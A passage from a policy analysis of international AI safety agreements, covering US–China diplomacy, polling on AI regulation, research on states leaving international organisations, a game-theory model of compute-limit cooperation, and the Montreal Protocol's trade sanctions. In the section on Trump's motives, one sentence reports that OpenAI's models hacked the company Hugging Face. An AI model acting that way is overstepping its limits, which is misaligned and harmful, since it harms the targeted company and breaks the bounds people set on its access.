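These arrangements depend heavily on the two leaders. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "As long as you and I are in charge". But an incident channel may last even when leaders change, because maintaining it places very little burden on a government. The hotline between Washington and Moscow has lasted since 1963, through the end of the Soviet Union and every change of American president.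 A compute limit would impose a large burden every year, so the hotline's survival is weak evidence about whether a limit would last.

### The case against global rules

Opponents of global AI rules usually object first that an international regulator would take decisions away from officials who answer to voters. Americans can vote out a president or a member of Congress who regulates AI badly, but they can't vote out a UN official. Opponents add that American courts and prosecutors can already act when a company causes harm.

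Opponents of global rules also worry about who would write them. China and its partners would have a large say in any body where each country had one vote, and many of the other members have no frontier AI companies that the rules could hurt. Landau criticized both the UN and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026. Americans who distrust the Chinese government have good reason to question why it should help set limits on American companies.

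American officials also appeal to the country's technological lead. "Governments didn't build the frontier of technology here. Our companies did," Landau said in June. Bessent argued in November that keeping this lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Helberg went further, saying that the real measure of sovereignty was the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. By that measure, a treaty that slowed American research would reduce the country's sovereignty even if Americans wrote all of it.

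### How supporters of an agreement can reply

The accountability argument is stronger against some agreements than others. A government exercises its sovereignty when it ratifies a treaty. The Permanent Court of International Justice, then the world court, ruled in 1923 that the right to make such commitments is an attribute of a sovereign state. American voters could still hold their government accountable for a treaty that the Senate approved and a later president could leave. But the objection still largely applies to a technical body that could tighten a compute limit between elections, such as the one MIRI proposes.

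National law also can't address some of the dangers. The Department of Justice can prosecute an American company, but it can't inspect a Chinese laboratory or make Beijing report an escaped model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise told the Security Council in September that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone. He suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify each other's promises.

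Rivals can still write international AI rules when a country refuses to take part. WAICO began with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, so China has little competition for influence inside it. The United States could avoid being outvoted by insisting on a veto or by negotiating directly with China, as it did in 2026.

The argument about the lead is harder to answer. Finke estimates that the American lead would be gone in about seven months if both countries agreed to stop at the current American level and China kept improving at its present pace until it got there. The leader therefore gives up more under an equal limit. Negotiators could set a lower cap for China or raise the cap in steps, but China would probably resist the first, and the second would only postpone the problem. The remaining reply is that a lead is worth little if nobody can control the leading model.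 This persuades only people who already take that danger seriously, and Trump has called the technology "almost completely good".

### China's support for the United Nations

China has called for UN-centred AI governance since at least 2023. According to the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), it does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, and at the White House in September he said AI should always remain under human control. China also endorsed both the Bletchley and Paris texts, so in this respect its record is steadier than the American one.

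Critics see self-interest in China's position. Roytburg argues that Xi's wording lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party. China wants the United States to loosen its controls on advanced chips, and a UN debate about fair access to AI can pressure Washington to do so. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". China could also use its Security Council veto to block any enforcement against it there.

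China's record on specific commitments gives the critics some support. In September 2024 China declined to endorse a nonbinding blueprint on military AI that about 60 countries accepted at a summit in Seoul. Neither China nor the United States endorsed a similar text in Spain in February 2026. Both governments seem more comfortable making promises about military AI to each other than to a large group of smaller states.

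China's motives matter less if inspectors can check what it does. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties without trusting each other's intentions. A government that supports UN governance for selfish reasons may still find it awkward to refuse inspections that the UN endorsed. But nobody has yet tested this by offering China a binding treaty with intrusive inspections.

### Populism, profit, rivalry or conviction?

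Trump's phrase "globalist scheme" is populist language, but American opposition to global AI rules looks different from Austria's revolt against the migration compact, where activists campaigned before the government refused to sign on. The American opposition came mostly from officials, who were making their argument before most voters had heard of any proposed treaty, so it fits the definition of backlash poorly.

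Industry interests explain part of the opposition. The June declaration put private companies at the centre of American policy, and AI firms would bear most of the direct cost of a limit. But the industry is divided. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Security Council for shared rules the day after Trump rejected them, while Roytburg reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the two men. Regulation can also benefit companies rich enough to comply with demanding safety rules. On 16 November the administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. This costs American chip companies sales, so their profits were clearly not the administration's first priority.

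The chip restrictions make much more sense as strategic rivalry. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the competitive value they place on AI makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. Rivalry can also explain why Trump accepted an incident channel, which does not slow either side, but no limit on development. Hostility to the UN is a better explanation than rivalry for the US vote against a UN panel that only writes reports.

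These motives are easily confused, and reports of Trump's speech in Shenzhen differ on a word that would help distinguish them. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), relying on notes from the White House press pool, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. Someone who objects only to globalist regulation could accept the same rule from Congress, but an opponent of any robust regulation would not.

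Trump's domestic policy suggests that he opposes AI regulation more broadly because he believes it holds back a valuable technology. In December 2025 he ordered the Department of Justice to challenge AI laws passed by American states, which an objection to foreign control can't explain. This belief and rivalry with China together probably explain Trump's own position more than populism does, although populist language helps the position win support and may explain the particular hostility to the UN.

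The mix of motives matters because each calls for a different response. Verification and a direct deal with China could address the rivalry, and keeping decisions with national governments could address the sovereignty objection. Neither would do much to persuade someone who thinks AI needs little regulation, and only evidence of danger seems likely to change that view. Trump moved from leaving AI "exactly where it is" to favouring minimum guardrails in eight weeks, without an election. Over the summer before this shift, OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and in September several AI leaders had called for a slowdown. Those events may have influenced him, but he may also have wanted something to announce in Shenzhen.

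### Agreements undone and agreements never made

Since 2023, governments have rarely abandoned an AI safety agreement they had already joined. More often, they have changed an institution's purpose, signed an agreement without acting on it, or refused to join one.

| Commitment | What happened to it | Undone or never made? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | It remains on paper, but later summits moved away from catastrophic risk | Neglected |
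| US–China AI talks, 2024 | They lapsed after one round under Biden, and a new dialogue began in 2026 | Lapsed, then replaced |
| American and British safety institutes and their network | They survived with new names, and the American remit changed most | Partly undone |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The United States signed it but has not ratified it | Never completed by the United States |
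| Paris statement, 2025 | The United States and Britain refused to endorse it | Never made by those two |
| Global rules through the UN | The United States rejected them before there was a text to sign | Never made |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | The leaders agreed to create it, but no operating details are public | Too new to classify |

The American institute is the closest example of a new government undoing a commitment, but it was a national agency that the executive could reorganise without asking any other country. The other cases concern whether governments join in the first place, which fits both the migration compact and Joller's provisional finding that populist leaders are slow to join organisations.

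States have not yet ratified a binding compute limit, so the record shows that opposition can block one but not how long one would last once ratified. The United States and China are the governments most able to change this, and their next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in a year.

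## Would voters attack an AI safety agreement or defend it?

The campaign against the migration compact spread so far because many people already disliked migration. Many people dislike AI too, but an AI safety agreement would restrict AI, whereas the compact's opponents said it would encourage migration. Public dislike of AI could therefore help an agreement, and a politician who attacked the agreement might lose votes. The evidence for this is strong for national rules but much weaker for international ones.

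### Rules at home

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast and that their government should do more to regulate it. The polling centre AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026 and found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about regulation, 65 percent said the government had done too little and 8 percent said too much. Some polls find smaller majorities or none. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, describes a September poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

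Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents were asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved such systems safe. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21. Yet 82 percent also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which is close to the proposed ban. People tend to agree with statements presented to them in polls, so the forced choices are better evidence.

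Another poll, by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. A treaty that required testing would probably start with wider support than the halt MIRI proposes.

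### Support for an international agreement

Americans support AI standards less when the standards involve coordinating with other countries. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 78 percent chose mandatory standards over no regulation, but only 55 percent supported coordinating standards with allies, and 26 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, 49 percent supported coordination. The question did not cover China, whose participation matters most and which Americans trust far less than they trust their allies.

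The most encouraging American result comes from a University of Maryland survey that gave respondents arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Between 60 and 64 percent found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that restraint could give enemies the upper hand. After hearing both sides, 74 percent still favoured the treaty, with no significant difference between the parties. This support may not extend to limits on large training runs, because weapons that choose their own targets are easier to dislike and banning them would cost the civilian economy very little.

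Americans may also trust international bodies more than their politicians do. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey from March and April 2025 that asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose an institution picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Seventy-two percent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. People who worried more about Chinese dominance were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but no more likely to choose a multinational body.

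The best evidence from several countries comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

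Across the seven countries, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large and came from five of the countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans showed no clear preference. The survey therefore found no public preference for international rules in the two countries whose participation matters most to a compute limit. Finke notes that data on support for limiting AI are sparse in most countries, so nobody knows much about how the public elsewhere would react to a treaty.

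### What voters say they would give up

Many Americans say they would accept slower AI progress. In a Gallup survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans and independents said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

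In a March 2025 survey by Change Research, most voters wanted to keep the American lead in AI and slow China down. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a later survey by the firm, of 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026, which asked them to weigh that lead against safety. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it.

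All three questions were about domestic rules. Voters should find a treaty that also bound China easier to accept, because it would put less of the American lead at risk. But it would also bring in inspectors and a foreign partner that many voters distrust. The pollsters did not ask about a treaty that bound the United States more tightly than China, or mention a specific sacrifice such as lower wages or a delayed medicine. The results are good evidence that the words "falling behind China" do not decide the issue for most voters, but only weak evidence of what those voters would tolerate for ten years.

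### A coalition with different reasons

Concern about AI crosses party lines but is more common among Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI, but neither party gained much from this. Labow reports that 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

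The two parties' voters agree less about foreign policy. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats wanted export controls on AI, the widest partisan gap it found. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* reports that 66 percent of Republicans saw China's rise as a threat in 2025, compared with half of all Americans. A bill to restrain American AI companies can win support from both parties' voters, but a treaty with Beijing would divide those supporters, because many of the Republicans among them also want to restrict China.

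Politicians in both parties have taken up the cause. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. According to *Reason* magazine, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban looks more promising, because a general ban does badly in polls that compare it with mandatory standards.

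On the right, Senator Josh Hawley and a Democrat proposed mandatory government testing of advanced models in September 2025. The following month, Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The cause suits populists, who can cast the owners of AI companies as a corrupt elite. But Bannon has also long opposed global institutions. Voters who share both views could support a ban passed by Congress but reject the same ban if an international body enforced it.

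The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first large test of whether these opinions affect votes. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Candidates in both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Before the election, the *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from the advocacy group Public Citizen cited a poll in which 76 percent of voters and 71 percent of Republicans preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI. Yet Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

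Transformer also judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that pro-safety groups did well. The best-known industry group, Leading the Future, began in 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The pro-safety side had industry money too, since Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action. The groups' records are weak evidence of whether their spending changed votes, because groups choose whom to support and a Democratic wave helped many candidates win. But the records do suggest that opposing AI regulation was not a great advantage in 2026.

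A new Congress could pass national AI laws if Trump signed them. A treaty would be harder because it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which would almost certainly require some Republican support. Even a large public majority in favour could not guarantee that support.

### Does promising to leave win votes?

*Public support for withdrawal from international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether withdrawal wins votes, from four survey experiments. Two of them used pairs of invented candidates for the 2028 presidential election. Just before the 2020 election, 1,824 attentive respondents each judged four pairs. The candidates' personal details and policies varied at random, including whether they would leave or remain in an "imperfect" international organisation.

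A candidate who wanted to leave the agreement gained about 5 percentage points among Republicans, but lost 6 to 10 points among Democrats and 4 to 5 among independents. Across all voters, the effect was close to zero in one version of the experiment and negative in the other. In the version that named each candidate's party, the Republican gain shrank and lost statistical significance once the researchers accounted for inattentive respondents. Promising to leave therefore looks like a poor way to win a general election, though it could still help in a Republican primary, where Democrats and many independents do not vote.

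The other two experiments tested whether a justification makes withdrawal more popular. In 2018, respondents read about an economic organisation in which American efforts had "come up short". Some also read a sentence giving one of three reasons to leave, which was that analysts thought the organisation had reduced national security, worsened the effects of globalisation or cost too much. Reading a reason raised support for leaving from 12 percent to 25 percent, and the three reasons had effects of similar size.

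In 2020 respondents read a campaign speech in which a candidate boasted of having pulled out of NATO, the World Trade Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. Adding that these bodies did not advance American interests raised the likelihood of voting for the candidate by about 6 percent, mostly because of independents. But a sentence about moving the organisations' headquarters, which the researchers had included as a dummy reason, worked almost as well. It added 0.13 points on a four-point scale of voting likelihood, compared with 0.16 for the national-interest sentence. Voters may respond to being given any reason at all. If so, a politician who wants to leave an agreement does not need a strong reason to win support for it.

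These experiments did not mention AI, and respondents had no stake in the organisations. The results follow the parties' general views on international cooperation, but opinion on AI safety is so far much less divided by party. Opinion on an AI safety agreement could follow either pattern. If voters saw it as a restraint on AI companies, attacking it would be risky for either party. If they saw it as another global institution, Republican voters might support leaving it even though most of them want AI rules.

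The public tends to favour staying in a body that the country has already joined. In the 2020 survey, 65 percent preferred to remain in imperfect organisations. The Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), which interviewed 1,254 adults between 26 May and 3 June, found that 55 percent opposed leaving NATO and 37 percent supported leaving, despite Trump's years of criticism. Yet 65 percent in the same survey agreed that the United States would be better served by withdrawing from international affairs and concentrating on problems at home. Politicians who wanted to leave an AI safety agreement would therefore do better to campaign against foreign entanglements in general than against the agreement itself.

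### How AI differs from migration

| | Migration compact in 2018 | A limit on frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salience | Migration had dominated European politics since 2015 | AI is a newer issue, but 74 percent of likely American voters expect it to become more important |
| Visible local effects | New arrivals, whom opponents linked to the text | Data centres and lost jobs, which voters link to AI itself |
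| Who pays | Almost nobody, since the text imposed no obligations | AI companies and their investors at first, and later anyone who would have gained from better AI |
| Who can be blamed | The UN, the EU and national elites | AI companies before the limit, and foreign inspectors, China or the limit's own supporters after it |
| Ease of misdescription | High, as with the false claim that it created a right to migrate | High, because few voters know what a training threshold is |

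The local effects of AI that voters can see build support for a limit at first, but that support may not last. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no AI rules, by 57 percent to 21. But a limit on the largest training runs would not necessarily close a data centre, lower an electricity bill or bring back a job lost to a model that already exists. Voters who supported the limit for those reasons might conclude after a few years that it had done nothing for them.

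Voters could also blame different people once a limit was in force. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Dario Amodei's November plan for AI legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. A similar attack on a treaty could target both technology billionaires and international officials, two elites that populists dislike. The attack would be harder to dismiss if leading AI companies had lobbied for the treaty, as several probably would.

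An AI agreement may be even easier to misrepresent than the migration compact. A cap of 10²⁵ operations means nothing to most people, so opponents could tell them it would ban chatbots or let foreigners inspect their computers. A *Reason* headline said the Sanders–Casar bill would "criminalize today's AI". Fair or not, that is much easier to remember than a list of precursor traits. In 2018 the compact's supporters left such claims unanswered for weeks. Supporters of an AI agreement would need to explain plainly what it allows before opponents gave their own account.

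### If voters blame a long limit for lost jobs or cures

Suppose a compute limit has been in force for six years without a disaster. Unemployment has risen, and a drug company says a model above the limit could have found a treatment sooner. The limit's defenders cannot point to anyone it saved, while a candidate campaigns against it with the family of a patient who died.

The argument about jobs would probably be the weaker one. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70 percent of Americans expected advances in AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, and a CBS News poll of 2,064 adults in May found that most younger and older people expected the same. Voters who believe this would be more likely to credit a limit on AI with protecting jobs than to blame it for destroying them. That could change if a country outside the agreement used better AI and its economy visibly grew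 faster.

Lost cures would probably be a more effective argument, because people already have hopes for AI in science. CBS News's September poll found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs. Polls in which voters accept slower progress do not show how they would react to a particular patient whom faster progress might have helped. The closest evidence is the 2018 experiment, in which one of the three reasons for leaving was that the organisation was "too costly for what the US gets from it". That reason raised support for leaving about as much as the others did, although the statistical evidence was slightly weaker. Most respondents still did not want to leave.

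A successful limit could also weaken its own support. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety over innovation was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. If the limit made AI seem less threatening, fewer people would hold those views. Similarly, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien found that Americans' demand for more defence spending fell after spending had risen. Attitudes to dangerous technologies also respond strongly to events, as attitudes to nuclear power did after the Fukushima disaster, so an AI accident could reverse the decline in support, though the limit is meant to prevent such accidents.

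Separate rules for medical models might weaken this attack, provided that developers could not use those models to get around the cap. Even without such rules, support would probably fall slowly, with one party turning against the cap before the other. The agreement's defenders would then have time to respond and perhaps to win an election.

### If a rival seems to be cheating

Suppose an American newspaper reports, citing intelligence officials, that China has secretly trained a model above the limit. China denies it, and inspectors need months to reach a conclusion. In the meantime, the president's opponents demand that the United States leave the agreement.

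Most Americans would be ready to believe a report that China was cheating. In a poll from 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project found that 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, including 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats. In the Reagan Institute's 2026 survey, 75 percent were concerned that China would develop more advanced AI than the United States. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think China is the leader in developing AI* (2026), based on a June survey, found that 36 percent thought China was ahead and 12 percent thought the United States was. People who already believe that China leads might find a report of cheating especially alarming.

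It is less certain how far this fear would turn voters against a limit. When America's New Majority Project asked people to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the share who wanted development as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33 percent. In the 2018 experiment, support for leaving an organisation also rose when analysts said it had harmed national security, but leaving remained a minority view. Both results are older than the current alarm about AI, and neither involved a report that another country had broken an agreement. Such a breach gives voters a reason to leave besides the fear of losing a race, because staying would seem unfair.

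The five European countries that left the landmine treaty may be a better guide than any of these polls. Once mainstream parties agreed that Russia's behaviour had made the treaty dangerous, almost nobody campaigned to keep it. A credible report of Chinese cheating could have the same effect in Washington, since politicians in both parties would find it hard to defend a limit that only their own country obeyed. Such a report would therefore be a greater danger to an agreement than anger over jobs or cures, which would probably divide the parties.

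A leader who already wanted to leave the agreement could exploit an ambiguous report, since voters cannot check it. Inspectors could correct a false report only if they worked quickly and the public believed them. Americans who doubt both their own politicians and China's might trust a finding from scientists more than one from politicians. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, international scientific organisations were among the bodies that adults most wanted to decide how advanced AI develops. That trust has not yet been tested by an accusation against a rival, and a president could still dismiss the inspectors as part of a global elite.

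## What happens when a major state leaves, and what could hold it in?

If an American president used such an accusation to withdraw the United States from a compute limit, the agreement would still exist on paper, and the other members would have to decide whether to keep their own promises. International organisations usually survive losing a member, even a large one. But an AI safety agreement would depend more on two countries than most organisations depend on any of their members.

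### Most organisations survive an exit

In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) counted 136 deaths among 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, a risk of about 0.7 percent a year. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, dissolved its secretariat or went ten years without a full meeting. They then compared organisations that had lost a member the year before with those that had not, allowing for differences such as size, region and purpose. For this they used hazard models, which estimate the chance that an organisation dies in a given year if it has survived until then.

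On average, an exit had no statistically significant effect on an organisation's risk of death, and neither did the number of members leaving. This is weak reassurance, because the central estimate is that an exit multiplies the risk by about 1.6, with a margin of error from 0.4 to more than 6. The range is wide because only about 7 percent of the deaths, or nine or ten organisations, followed any withdrawal. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an earlier draft by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, found that the risk rose as a larger share of members left, so the result seems sensitive to the method.

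The exit of a founding member did have a significant effect, multiplying an organisation's risk of ending by about five. Even then, a typical organisation would have roughly a 96 percent chance of surviving the following year. The exit may also be a symptom of decline rather than its cause. In 1982 the United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, declined to sign its new treaty. The council ended in 1990, but new technology and supply from non-members had already made it almost impossible for the council to prop up the price of tin.

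Most surprisingly, organisations that lost economically powerful members tended to survive longer. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that such exits prompt reforms or unite the remaining members. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1996, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, and all 12 survived.

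But the estimate behind this result puts the risk of death at practically zero, which usually happens when a sample contains no deaths in the year after such an exit. It is therefore safer to conclude that an organisation rarely dies soon after a powerful state leaves than that the exit protects it. In the same study, organisations did better when the departing state later returned, but a state can return only to an organisation that still exists.

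An agreement's survival is also a weak test of its success, because it can continue after a major state leaves without restraining that state. Japan announced in 2018 that it would leave the International Whaling Commission, and after leaving, it was no longer bound by the ban on commercial whaling and resumed the practice. The commission continued, perhaps with fewer disputes. If the United States or China left an agreement limiting compute, the remaining members could likewise keep meeting, inspecting one another and approving budgets while the state that left trained models with as much compute as it chose.

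The International Bauxite Association is a closer parallel to an AI safety agreement than most of the organizations that survived a major member's departure. Countries that mined bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, created it in 1974. Australia, which produced about 30 percent of the world's supply, announced in 1991 that it would leave, and the association was defunct by 1997. It needed a large share of world production to influence the market, and budget reform could not make up for the loss of Australia's share.

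### An agreement that rests on two states

The researchers left two organisations out of their analysis, the G3 (a trade group of Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela) and CENTO (a Cold War alliance), because a member's exit and the organisation's end were almost the same event. This was sensible for a statistical study, but it removed the cases that an AI safety agreement would most resemble. An agreement to limit compute could have a hundred members and still depend on the United States and China.

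The agreement could also fail before either state left. Each state has to judge how long the other will stay, and that depends partly on elections or leadership changes that neither current government controls. A simple repeated game, with invented numbers, illustrates how this could matter.

Two states meet once per period, which could be a four-year term of office. While both keep to the limit, each earns c per period. A state that cheats without warning earns d for one period, then the other stops cooperating for good and each earns p per period, where d > c > p. In each period there is a probability q that the partner's next government will leave, after which both earn p. The weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one is δ.

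Both states can count on p whatever happens, so it is simplest to measure everything as a gain over p. A state that cheats gains d − p once. A state that cooperates gains c − p now, and if its partner stays, it faces the same position again next period. If W is the total gain from cooperating, then:

W = (c − p) + δ(1 − q)W, and so W = (c − p) / (1 − δ(1 − q))

Cooperation holds only if W is at least d − p, which rearranges to:

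δ(1 − q) ≥ (d − c) / (d − p)

With c = 3, d = 5, p = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. The gain from cheating is always 4, while the gain from cooperating falls quickly as the partner becomes less reliable.

| Chance that the partner leaves each period (q) | δ(1 − q) | Gain from cooperating | Gain from cheating | Does cooperation hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 20 | 4 | Yes |
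| 0.2 | 0.72 | 7.1 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 4 | Only just |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 3.6 | 4 | No |

A probability of one half is plausible, since a foreign government would assume roughly that if one of two evenly matched American parties had promised to leave. Even if the current president were sincere about the agreement, Beijing would have a reason to start cheating now. Washington could work this out too, and would then have a reason to cheat first. Fear of a future reversal can therefore end cooperation while both governments still want it.

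Cooperation can fail when both states are unreliable, even if neither is unreliable enough to end it alone. If only one state had a 30 percent chance of leaving, the left-hand side would be 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, and cooperation would hold. If both did, it would be 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.44, and cooperation would fail.

The basic game also understates the harm a departure can do, because it assumes that both states fall to p together. A state that left a compute limit might get ahead before its partner could respond. If the partner earned 0 instead of 1 for one period after the departure, the highest q that cooperation could survive would drop from 0.44 to 0.36. If faster detection of cheating cut d from 5 to 4, cooperation could survive a q of up to 0.63.

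The game is too harsh in some respects. Breakdown in the game is permanent, but states that leave an agreement sometimes return, as the United States did to the Paris Agreement. Real governments can also respond to a breach by suspending part of an agreement. These possibilities would let cooperation survive a somewhat higher q, but they would not remove the problem.

Outside incentives could change these numbers. Suppose membership gave each state an extra benefit worth 1 per period while the agreement lasted, and a state that cheated kept the benefit until the agreement broke down. Then c would be 4, d would be 6, and cooperation could last with q as high as 0.56. The benefit might also lower q by making politicians less keen to promise an exit. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the economist Scott Barrett made the underlying point about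 climate treaties, that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute".

### Trade limits and money in the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the usual example of an agreement that gave states such an assurance. It made staying out expensive and joining affordable, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

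The original text of UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing countries inside the treaty could not export the chemicals to non-members either. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals and then ban imports of those products from non-members. A country that stayed out to keep making refrigerators with the old chemicals would therefore lose many of its foreign customers, and more each time another country joined.

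When members added new groups of chemicals to the treaty, they also added import bans for those groups as penalties, as the amended text from UNEP shows. This gave states a reason to ratify the amendments as well as the original treaty. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of those amendments. That would fit with market access being a motive, but countries that open up to trade may also be more cooperative in general.

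In 1990 the members agreed that richer countries would pay into a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after holding out for this kind of help. Poorer countries also had ten more years to comply. A game-theory analysis, *Who will win the ozone game?*, identifies this grace period as a cause of instability and argues that poorer countries could have bargained for larger payments.

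*Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (Barrett, 2009) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to credible sanctions, good enforcement and a clear, tangible goal, and contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol, which achieved little. A sanction is credible if the countries imposing it would want to carry it out. Montreal's import bans met this test fairly well because they shielded members' own chemical companies from cheaper competitors abroad. Elsewhere Barrett criticises Kyoto for putting every gas and every sector into one agreement, which limited enforcement of the whole to what was possible for the gas or sector where it was weakest. An AI safety agreement could avoid that mistake by starting with something countable, such as large clusters of advanced chips, and leaving harder subjects to separate agreements.

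It is hard to say how much the trade limits contributed, because companies developed affordable substitutes at about the same time. The United States supported the treaty from the start for domestic reasons, so nobody had to use the limits against it. The protocol is therefore good evidence that trade limits can help bring in hesitant countries once the major producers are members, but it is no evidence that they can keep a major producer from leaving.

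The conventions on endangered species and on hazardous waste also restrict trade with non-members, though with quite different designs (Shepherd 2014, *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*). The waste treaty, the Basel Convention, allows members to make separate deals with non-members. The United States signed it in 1990 but has never ratified it, and trades waste with many of its members under such deals.

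### How the United States escaped the global minimum tax

In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories endorsed a plan to tax large multinational companies at 15 percent or more wherever they earn profits. Governments had been undercutting one another's tax rates for years. The planners expected some to stay out, so they tried to design a tax that no country could defeat by refusing to join. Mason (2022) explains the design in *A Wrench in GLOBE's Diabolical Machinery*.

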